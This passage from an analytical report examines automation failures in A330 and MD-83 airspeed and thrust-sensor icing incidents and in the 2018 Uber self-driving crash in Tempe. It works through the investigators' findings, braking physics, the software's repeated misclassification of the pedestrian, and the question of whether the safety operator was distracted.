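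By the pilots' account, the human backup worked as intended, but they had several advantages over the crew of Flight 447. They flew in daylight. Their aircraft had optional software that shows a caution and sounds a chime when the airspeed sources differ by more than 16 knots, so they could see what the problem was. Their altitude reading was only about 5 feet off, because an iced probe affects it much less on Northwest's A330-300 than on the A330-200 that Air France was flying, so they had no false loss of altitude to correct. They had probably also heard about the Air France crash, which would have made them quicker to suspect the airspeed readings.

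The only evidence that the crew used the checklist is their own statement. The voice recorder had recorded over the event before landing. The flight data show a steady altitude, but other crews held theirs without using the procedure. The BEA's group of 13 flights includes one Northwest flight. If it is this one, the crew's account conflicts with the BEA's finding that nobody applied the procedure.

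### A longer failure and a shorter one

A month earlier, on 21 May, the crew of TAM flight 8091 from Miami to São Paulo had problems after turning the automation back on too soon. The aircraft was at 37,000 feet south of Haiti when the captain's airspeed reading fell from 260 knots to about 60. About a minute later, the copilot's reading began to fluctuate too, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain took over and flew on the standby instruments, which he said still looked normal.

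About six seconds after disconnecting, the autopilot briefly re-engaged twice. The computers require two airspeeds that agree within 20 knots, but two probes iced in the same way can give the same wrong speed. The autopilot raised the nose, and the captain then made control inputs. The pitch reached about 7 degrees, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, and the pilot reported a stall warning. According to the NTSB, the aircraft later sank to about 36,500 feet before the readings recovered, about three and a half minutes after they first dropped. The BEA found that crews in two of its 13 cases also re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeeds agreed but were both wrong.

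*Aviation Accident Summary DCA09IA064* reproduces the NTSB's analysis of the Northwest and TAM flights. The agency found that the TAM crew's attempt to re-engage the autopilot, followed by their stick inputs, worsened the flight's change of altitude, but that the aircraft was never in danger of stalling. It also judged the existing procedures sufficient to prevent a dangerous situation. That judgement applies to the procedures as written, which call for the autopilot to be off, so the TAM crew got into difficulty partly by departing from them.

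Jetstar flight 12, from Japan to Australia on 28 October 2009, is the best documented case of a crew that followed procedure. *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam 28 October 2009* (2011), by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reconstructs the flight second by second. The airspeed on the captain's display fell from about 250 knots to 50 and recovered within five seconds. The crew confirmed that pitch and thrust were normal, compared the three airspeeds and found that they agreed. They re-engaged the autopilot 16 seconds after it had disconnected. It disconnected again 40 seconds later, when two airspeed sources disagreed for about two seconds, and the crew switched to the other autopilot. The flight path did not change and no stall warning sounded.

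The pilots followed their manual, which required very little. The procedure ended once the three speeds agreed again, so the crew never had to fly without a speed reading, which they might have found harder. The captain had 18,722 flying hours but could not recall any simulator training for this fault, and most of the airline's A330 pilots had received none. They had usually moved over from the smaller A320, and the company that trained them on the A320 had left the subject out, although Airbus had recommended teaching it since 2003. The good result on Flight 12 therefore does not show that the airline's pilots were ready for a failure lasting three minutes.

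### Air Algérie flight 5017

On the night of 24 July 2014, an MD-83 operated by the Spanish company Swiftair for Air Algérie took off from Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso for Algiers. The crew steered around a storm and levelled off at 31,000 feet. Soon afterwards the aircraft stalled and crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board. The automation had again received false readings because of ice, but this time the ice had blocked pressure sensors in the engines rather than the pitot probes.

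The MD-83's automatic throttle uses a quantity called the engine pressure ratio (EPR) to judge how much thrust an engine is producing:

EPR = pressure at the engine's exhaust / pressure at its inlet

If ice covers the inlet sensor, the measured inlet pressure is too low and the ratio comes out too high. For example, a pressure reading 10% too low makes the ratio about 11% too high (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11; these figures are illustrative, not from the investigation). The automatic throttle keeps the ratio below a limit, so it held both engines below the thrust they needed to stay at 31,000 feet. The engines' anti-icing system would have heated the sensors with hot air, but the crew had probably not switched it on, as the Insurance Journal (2015) reported from the BEA's interim findings. The A330's probes, by contrast, heat automatically in flight.

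As the aircraft slowed, its wings had to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude. Lift depends on the square of the speed, so an aircraft that loses a fifth of its speed needs a lift coefficient (the lift its wings produce at a given speed) 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as high. The altitude reading looks normal while this happens, but the autopilot can hold altitude this way only until the wing stalls.

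Unlike the crew of Flight 447, the pilots had no alarm at the start, because the automation kept flying while the safety margin disappeared. They had to notice the falling speed and rising nose themselves. The accident therefore began more like Tempe than Flight 447, although the pilots later had more warning than the Tempe operator. Mali's accident investigation commission, CEAIAC, concluded in its *Final Report Accident near Gossi Mali to MD83 24 July 2014* (2016) that they had been slow to recognise both signs. According to the findings listed by the Aviation Safety Network, the pilots were busy avoiding the storm and having trouble communicating with air traffic control, which may explain the delay.

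The aircraft then began to shake, the stickshaker rattled the control column, and the stall warning sounded, but the crew did not react to any of them. According to an investigators' statement in Aviación Digital's *#AH5017 Hubo dos «avisos» o tres (2002/2005/2014) antes del accidente del MD83*, the recorded data showed no stall recovery manoeuvre. Just after the stall, the control surfaces were still deflected to raise the nose and roll right. The aircraft hit the ground at high speed.

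A lack of flying hours does not explain this. The captain had 12,988 hours, including 10,007 on the type, and the copilot had 7,016, including 6,180 on the type, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of an MD-83 near Gossi*. The investigators could not fully explain the crew's actions because the cockpit voice recorder was faulty and damaged, according to 50SkyShades' *Air Algerie crash in Mali caused by anti-icing failure*. The crew could still have prevented the stall after the sensors iced over, although Naharnet's *Report Blames Deadly Air Algerie Crash on Pilot Errors* attributes the accident largely to the anti-icing switch. The operator also bore responsibility, and a court later convicted it, as ch-aviation's *French court finds Swiftair guilty of corporate manslaughter* reports.

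Other crews had caught the same fault in time. The investigators knew of at least two similar events, in June 2002 and June 2014, neither with serious consequences. In the 2002 event, Spirit Airlines flight 970 was cruising at 33,000 feet in an MD-82, a close relative of the MD-83, when ice crystals blocked the inlet sensors on both engines. The calculated pressure ratios were too high and both engines lost thrust, but the crew noticed the drop in speed, according to Aviación Digital. Noticing early made recovery much easier, because an aircraft that has slowed but not stalled still responds normally. The 2014 event happened less than two months before the crash, which left little time to learn from it.

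### Why these flights do not give a recovery rate

All 13 crews in the BEA's study kept control, but it doesn't follow that the chance of recovery is close to 100%. Suppose that the flights were a random sample and that each crew had the same probability p of losing control. The chance of 13 successes in a row is then (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Thirteen flights without a loss of control are too few to rule out, at the usual 95% level, that one crew in five would lose control (author's arithmetic). The sample was also not random. The investigators included only flights with a crew report, which excludes any flight whose crew died, so the result is partly due to how they chose the flights.

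According to the ATSB, Airbus attributed 36 events on the A330 and A340 between November 2003 and August 2009 to ice blocking at least two probes. If Flight 447 was the only loss among roughly that many events, the failure rate was about 3%. But that count is certainly incomplete, since US rules did not normally require airlines to report such events to the NTSB. When Northwest searched its own flight data, it found ten similar occurrences in the two years before flight 8. The Jetstar aircraft had the same fault in March 2009, but nobody investigated it until the October event.

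Almost all the missing events would be recoveries, because a crash is much harder to overlook than a brief speed fault, so the true failure rate is probably below 3%. If none of Northwest's ten occurrences was already on Airbus's list, adding them alone would lower the rate to about 2%, and nobody knows how many other airlines had similar records. The MD-80 family, which includes the MD-82 and MD-83, has too few known cases for even this rough calculation. Investigators' count of "at least two" precursors does not establish how often the fault occurred.

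Even a better count would combine very different situations. The faults lasted from a few seconds to more than three minutes, some crews had a message that named the problem, and pilots flying after June 2009 had good reason to think about iced probes. At least 27 of the 36 events on Airbus's list involved the same model of probe, which regulators later ordered removed from the fleet, so the list is weak evidence about aircraft with other probes. Counting recoveries also treats the violent TAM flight of 2003 and the uneventful Jetstar flight as equal successes.

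The tasks also differed, because the 13 crews had to keep a flying aircraft level, whereas the pilots of Flights 447 and 5017 eventually had to recognise a full stall and recover from it. None of the 13 crews had to do that, so their success doesn't show how often pilots manage it.

The evidence that crews rarely applied the procedure is stronger than the evidence for any recovery rate. If the 13 flights were typical, the same arithmetic makes it unlikely that more than about one crew in five applied it. Selection could distort this estimate too, because crews who followed the procedure smoothly may have had less to report. But the 17 accounts the BEA collected separately also show crews rarely using it, and 15 of those accounts came from flights outside the group of 13.

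## Tempe: how the Uber system tracked a pedestrian and did not brake

Unlike the A330s' computers, which received false data because of ice, Uber's car had usable data almost from the start. Its radar detected Elaine Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the driving system kept tracking her until the car hit her. The errors were in how the software interpreted the measurements and in how little its designers let it do once it predicted a collision.

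### From detection to braking

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. The software combined their data into a model of the car's surroundings. It tracked each object, calculated its speed and heading, and labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where the object would go next. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software based each prediction on a goal and the object's tracking history. The goal was the typical behaviour of that kind of object in that place, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The tracking history was the positions where the sensors had already detected the object, which show which way it is moving, whatever its label.

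The software assigned no goal to objects it labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their measured movement, and only if it had continuously detected them as a pedestrian.

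The software then compared each predicted path with the car's planned path. If the two met, it changed the plan, usually by slowing or steering gently. It had separate rules for emergencies, in which gentle changes would not be enough.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had sped up from 35 to 44 mph as the speed limit rose. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median, where the road widens for two left-turn lanes. She was walking from the car's left to its right. The NTSB drew up this timeline from Uber's data:

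| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
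| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that Herzberg would enter the car's path. It then detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it to the right. The plan was reasonable for a stationary object, which is how the software treated her, but Herzberg was walking to the right. Three-tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

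The car lost some speed in these last seconds because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction on its route, not for the pedestrian. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact.

The software never predicted Herzberg's path across the road. In its last prediction, it classified her as a bicycle and assigned her path to the car's own lane, just as it had earlier assigned her to the left lane. It apparently treated her as a cyclist riding along the lane ahead. It detected the danger because she was already in front of the car.

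### Why the software never predicted a crossing

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's recorded positions and started again. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as treating Herzberg each time as a brand new object. Someone watching her for five seconds would have seen a person cross several metres of road at a steady pace.

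The short tracking histories that the system kept were of little use. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it used lidar data to label Herzberg a "vehicle", and it kept that label at 3.9 seconds. A person on foot moves about half a metre in that time (author's estimate). That is very little sideways movement for a vehicle in a lane, and the software predicted that she would continue along the lane, which was the goal it assigned to a vehicle. The same thing happened at 2.5 seconds, a tenth of a second after the label had changed to "bicycle". That label held for another second, in which Herzberg walked more than a metre (author's estimate), but the NTSB's table shows no new prediction until the label changed again.

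The timeline does not entirely follow from the rules. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software labelled the pedestrian a bicycle and treated her as stationary, but when it labelled her a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds, it assigned her a goal at once. The NTSB does not explain the difference, though it cautions that path prediction depended on many more factors than its table lists.

The agency attributes the failure to the combination of the missing crossing goal, the changing labels and the lost tracking history. Correcting either the labels or the history might have been enough. If the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted the crossing from her measured speed. If it had kept her history, her sideways movement would have been visible under any label. A crossing goal would have helped only if the software had also identified her as a pedestrian, which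 it never did.

This makes one of the NTSB's statements slightly misleading. The agency writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But elsewhere it states that the system could identify pedestrians in such places and did not assign them the goal of crossing. The absence of a crosswalk therefore explains why the system didn't predict that she would cross better than it explains why the system mislabeled her. The investigators give no detailed reason for the wrong labels, noting only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. A person pushing a bicycle at night may be particularly hard to identify.

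A crosswalk might not have saved her. If the software had switched between the same labels there, it would still have lost her tracking history at each change, and it would not have assigned her a pedestrian's goal while it labeled her a vehicle or an unknown object. No one has reported testing this, but the possibility suggests that jaywalking accounts for only part of the failure.

### One second without braking

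Uber's rules for emergencies took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. The company defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require either of two things:

- braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity
- increasing or reducing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), a rate of change that engineers call jerk

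When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether it could avoid a collision within the two limits. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It was not allowed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

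These rules left the software very little room to brake in a real emergency. A situation counted as an emergency only if the car could not avoid a collision within its limits. A second later, the car would normally be closer to the hazard and would have to brake even harder to avoid it. The software could therefore brake hard only if the situation had improved during that second, for instance because a pedestrian had stepped back or the hazard had turned out to be less serious. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

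In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg (author's calculation from the recorded speeds). The NTSB could not tell whether the system had started slowing the car before the operator turned the wheel and disengaged the system.

Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. Sudden braking is dangerous because the car behind can hit the test car. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking, so the figure does not show that false alarms caused them. The agency accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but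 it criticised Uber for combining this delay with a design that barred the car from braking to reduce the force of a crash, which removed a layer of protection.

Accounts of the crash differ on this point partly because the NTSB revised its own account. Its 2018 *Preliminary Report* repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for "erratic vehicle behavior". It gave the braking threshold as 6.5 m/s² and the moment of recognition as 1.3 seconds before impact, and stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected the numbers to 7 m/s² and 1.2 seconds. It described a delay followed by restricted braking and a late alarm, rather than no emergency braking.

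### How much braking could have achieved

A short calculation shows how much the delay cost. All the figures in this part are the author's arithmetic from the speeds and limits in the NTSB's report. When action suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance needed to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a is

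d = v² / 2a

so at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² the car needed 19.3² / 14, or about 27 metres. It could not have stopped in time even if full braking had begun instantly.

The limit on jerk ruled out instant braking. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds left. When deceleration increases from zero at a constant rate j, a car loses ½jt² of speed in time t. In 1.2 seconds it would lose ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph.

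If Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake to reduce the impact, but kept the jerk limit (the cap on how quickly braking could build up), the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The impact speed might have been closer to 32 mph if the braking had added to the slowing already under way for the turn. Instant braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the speed at the same point to about 18 mph. The jerk limit therefore mattered more at this stage than the better-known delay.

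Police tests found that the car itself could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. It could have stopped about a metre short of Herzberg if it had braked fully from the first instant, but real brakes take a little time to build up force.

The comparison assumes that the car had to stop, but slowing down would also have given Herzberg more time to walk clear. With instant braking at 7 m/s², the car would have reached the point of impact in about 1.6 seconds instead of 1.2, giving her time to walk about half a metre further. She was walking towards the car's right side and was hit slightly right of the centre of its front, so another half metre might have turned the collision into a glancing blow or a near miss. The measurements are not precise enough to determine which.

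Predicting her path earlier would have helped far more. Stopping from about 44 mph within both of Uber's limits takes around 42 metres, with 26 metres covered while the braking builds up and 16 at full braking. The car was that far away about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted a bicycle travelling along the next lane, the car was about 48 metres away. If the software had correctly predicted a person crossing at that point, the car could have stopped without exceeding either limit, and by Uber's definition there would have been no emergency. Because the predictions were wrong, the car did not brake while ordinary braking would have worked, and the emergency rules then prevented it from doing much in the time left.

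An earlier alarm, sounded when action suppression began, would probably have achieved less, because the operator would have heard it only about a fifth of a second before she looked up anyway.

### Volvo's disabled braking system

The Volvo XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a package that warned the driver of a collision ahead and included automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent whether or not the driver reacts. The version in Uber's car could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when an operator drove by hand but switched off automatically when Uber's system took control.

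Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking system. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake at once. These were real engineering problems, but the companies solved both after the crash. Switching the Volvo system off broke no federal rule, because cars were not required to have such a system.

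As a result, the car had weaker automatic emergency protection under computer control than under a human driver. Volvo's system could brake to soften a crash, whereas Uber's could brake hard only to prevent one. The NTSB found that in some respects the Uber system was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. The simulation kept the car's known position and speed but used 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, varying her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated system detected her as a collision risk at a distance of 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and began braking 1.4 seconds before it.

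With no response from the driver, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to get past in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The warning could also have helped. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away, and full braking at 0.92 g would have stopped it in about 22 metres. A driver who heard the warning would have had around 1.3 seconds to react and still stop in time (author's arithmetic). That is little time for someone looking at a phone, but even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

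The simulation may be a favourable estimate, because Volvo made the system and ran the test itself, and the model assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The 17 successes also don't amount to a probability of 85%, because nobody knows how likely each variation was. Some of the numbers fit poorly with the NTSB's description of City Safety, which says the pedestrian function worked at speeds of up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The car was doing a little over 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and slowing from there to below 10 mph means losing more than 33 mph. The NTSB's report does not reconcile these figures.

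Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, a little slower than the car in Tempe was travelling.

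David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar view. Claims Journal (2018) reported that he judged the Volvo system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but quoted him as saying only that Herzberg might possibly have survived.

A braking system that does well in one test may not do well on a dark road. In 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 25 mph, by day and by night, with an adult-sized target crossing in front of them in either ordinary or high-visibility clothing. At night the results differed widely between cars, and in some cases the system lost the target completely (AAA, *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). AAA tested newer cars at a lower speed, so its results do not show what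 the Volvo would have done, but they are a good reason to doubt any simulation that assumes perfect sensors.

Based on the evidence, City Safety would probably have at least reduced the speed of the impact, and quite possibly have prevented the crash. It would not have needed to predict Herzberg's path several seconds ahead or rely on the operator.

### Inside the operating domain but outside the design envelope

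Developers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they consider the system fit to operate. US government guidance from 2016 listed what it should cover, including the roads, the geographical area, the speed range and conditions such as weather. For the Tempe tests, Uber set these limits:

| Condition | What Uber allowed | On the night of the crash |
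|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped urban and rural routes, no highways | Mapped city street |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Just under 45 mph when Herzberg was first detected |
| Light | Day, night and twilight | Night, with street lighting |
| Weather | Anything except heavy rain and snow | No rain or snow |
| Road surface | Wet or dry, but no accumulated snow | Dry |

The car met every condition. The software enforced the geographical limit, since an operator could engage it only on a mapped route, but the operator had to observe limits such as the weather.

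None of these conditions covered how other people on the road would behave. A car could be on the right road, at the right speed and in the right weather, and still meet something its software could not handle. Herzberg's crossing happened within the declared domain, but it was outside the design envelope in the sense that Uber's engineers had not provided for a person crossing mid-block.

The software had some ability to deal with people away from crosswalks. If it had consistently labelled the pedestrian as one, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement. But that ability depended on conditions that Uber had not written into the domain and that nobody in the car could check. The operator could not know that the software had labelled the person ahead a vehicle or discarded her tracking history.

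Excluding mid-block crossings from the domain would not have solved the problem either. An operator can stop testing when it snows but cannot prevent every pedestrian from stepping into a city street. The software therefore had to handle such crossings or drive slowly enough to stop for one it had not predicted. If it could do neither, something else had to catch the error.

The crossing seems to have been foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Where Herzberg crossed, brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to a crosswalk 380 feet away. The city later counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch of road in 24 hours, but a nearby concert probably inflated the count, which also does not show how many people crossed the road. No pedestrian injuries had been recorded there in ten years, but the NTSB concluded that, even without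 a local accident record, anyone testing in a city should expect people to cross mid-block.

Uber expected jaywalkers but left it to the operators to deal with them. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the hazards covered in operator training, along with cyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies as stand-ins for pedestrians. The operator in the Tempe crash and some of her colleagues told investigators that they routinely came across jaywalkers while the software was driving.

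## Tempe: why the vehicle operator was not watching the road

The operator in the Tempe car was looking down, so she did not see Herzberg in time. A camera recorded this, and her lawyers later accepted it, but they disputed what she was looking at. Researchers disagree about whether automation complacency, the usual term for such behaviour, explains why she was not watching the road.

### What the camera recorded

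The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB found that the operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 35 mph to travel more than 400 metres. It happened on her first lap of the route, 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

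The operator looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final one began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds. She had looked down for longer at other times that evening without consequence.

The NTSB estimated that the operator looked up about one second before impact. Tempe police put it at 0.5 seconds, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). By either estimate she had almost no time left, so her steering just before impact was not a slow reaction. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

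### Watching or listening

Her account was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show. About 15 minutes before the drive started, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of view. Investigators found a slot there that could hold a phone at a good angle for the driver. Police wrote in their report, quoted by Quartz, that her face sometimes seemed to "show a smirk or laugh" while looking down. They concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018).

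The operator told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her company phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log contradicts that last claim. She also denied using her phones at the time of the crash, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018).

Kratter and Morrison, who defended her against a later criminal charge, gave a different account. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that police had confused her two phones. They said the phone near her right knee was her work phone, which had a black case and did not have the Hulu streaming app. Her personal phone, in a gold case, was playing the programme through the car's speakers, they said, and she was only listening, which Uber allowed. They wrote that the video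 shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash from what looks like the passenger seat. They claimed she had been looking down at Slack, a messaging app that Uber required operators to monitor throughout their shift.

The argument about the phones is specific enough to check against the video and the phone records. The claim about Slack has less evidence. The lawyers produced no messages from that night, and they believed that the software police used in 2018 could not recover them. Their account also conflicts with what the operator had told investigators about where her phones were and whether she was using them. Uber's written policy banned phone use while operating a car, and the NTSB's list of an operator's duties does not include reading messages. The policy and the list do not disprove the claim, because a company can ban phone use and still expect quick replies.

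Phoenix New Times reported that Tempe police issued a denial. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022) reports that prosecutors called the lawyers' version an alternative account that the operator could present at trial. The operator's smirks and laughter fit watching a programme a little better than listening to one, but they could also have been reactions to a message.

She was not watching the road in either version, but the versions differ in who caused the distraction. If she was watching television, she broke a rule she knew. If she was reading work messages, Uber had given its only lookout a second task that required her to look away.

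### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the following days could see considerably more than the car's camera had recorded. One of the six nearby street lights was out when police arrived, but the investigators judged that the rest lit Herzberg's path well enough. In the car's video, she appears about two seconds before impact, shoes first, and looks almost impossible to avoid. After watching it, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the crash would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving, but her officers later found otherwise.

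Four days after the crash, police tested how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. An officer of about her height, in similar dark clothes, stood just off the median with a bicycle while another officer drove the Uber car towards the site at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres), which takes nearly ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. That is probably the best case, since the driver knew somebody would be there and had plenty of time to look. The operator's lawyers accused the police of overstating the distance at which the operator could have seen Herzberg.

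The NTSB relied less on that test in its analysis. It found that the operator had a clear line of sight from 5.6 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 350 feet away, until the collision. The car was then leaving a long curve, where drivers do not usually scan beyond their own lanes. From 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight. The car was about 243 feet from the crash site, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left, where an attentive driver would normally have been looking.

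By this report's own calculation, such a driver could have started full braking as late as about 1.1 seconds before the moment of impact and still stopped in time. Full braking at 0.92 g from about 44.5 mph would have stopped the car in about 22 metres, and the car covered its last 22 metres in about 1.1 seconds.

The NTSB set an earlier deadline for braking, about 2 seconds before impact, apparently because it calculated that the car would take 2.1 seconds to stop. This is stricter than necessary, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one that keeps its speed. The car was about 38 metres away 2 seconds before impact, so if it had started braking then, it would have stopped about 16 metres short of Herzberg.

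A driver also needs time to react. The NTSB does not give a reaction time, so the values below are assumptions:

| Assumed reaction time | Latest moment to notice Herzberg, braking at 1.1 seconds | Latest moment, with the NTSB's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1 seconds before impact | 3.0 seconds before impact |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.6 seconds before impact | 3.5 seconds before impact |
| 2.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds before impact | 4.5 seconds before impact |

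Only the last figure falls before the car reached the straight road. Kratter and Morrison used the stricter deadline to argue that the operator would have had only 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg and respond, so the crash might have happened anyway. But 1.8 seconds is enough for a driver who reacts in 1 or 1.5 seconds, and the distance calculation gives about 2.8 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

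### What Uber asked the operator to do

The NTSB's estimate is for an attentive driver, but the operator was supervising a car that was supposed to drive itself. Uber told operators to watch the road and the system, and to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They were to take over in an emergency, but only if a collision was truly imminent, not because of a system error or a misclassified object. They also had to record unusual events on the tablet.

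This instruction delays braking, because a driver who sees someone walking across the next lane slows down, whereas a supervisor may reasonably wait to see whether the car will. Until about 2.2 seconds before impact, the car could still have stopped for Herzberg within Uber's braking limits. An operator who waited until then would have had 1.1 seconds to react and begin full braking in time to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she would have been too late to stop, but the car would have hit Herzberg at about 25 mph instead of 39 (author's arithmetic). Hovering a foot above the brake should shorten the reaction time, which was one of Uber's reasons for that position. Even so, a supervisor who did the job as described had a much smaller margin than the NTSB's attentive driver.

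The operator had joined Uber in June 2017. Training lasted at least three weeks and took place in a classroom, on a closed course and on public roads. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, and in the final week they rode with a mentor who decided whether they were ready. Uber had never reprimanded her, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Shifts could include ten hours of driving. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours but recommended one every two and a half. Both intervals are far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display.

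She had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times with the software driving, about 820 miles in total. Her lawyers wrote that all these circuits passed without incident and that she never met a jaywalker on them. She had told the NTSB that she routinely met jaywalkers, which is consistent with her lawyers' account only if she met them on Uber's other routes.

Seventy-three good circuits are weak evidence of safety, though they can make an operator very confident. The same calculation as for the 13 A330 and A340 flights gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/73), or about 4% per circuit, so her experience could not rule out a failure that required the operator to intervene quickly once in every 25 circuits (author's arithmetic). The fleet's roughly 50,000 trips over the route should have given Uber a much better estimate than any single operator's.

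Uber's earlier crashes would also have given her little warning that her car might hit a person. In 33 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian had vandalised a stopped car. The test car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post that stuck out into its lane. In the other, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

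### From two operators to one

When the operator began training, every test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything unusual. She started in the second role. In September and October 2017, Uber fitted the cars with the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and combined the two jobs. She switched to training as a sole operator on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

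Uber called the change an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. Its spokesman told the *New York Times* that the second person had been there for data tasks, not safety. The NTSB disagreed, arguing that the second operator could also have spotted a hazard and that their presence reminded the person at the wheel of their duties. The combined job also required the only lookout to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, though she did not use it in the last 19 minutes.

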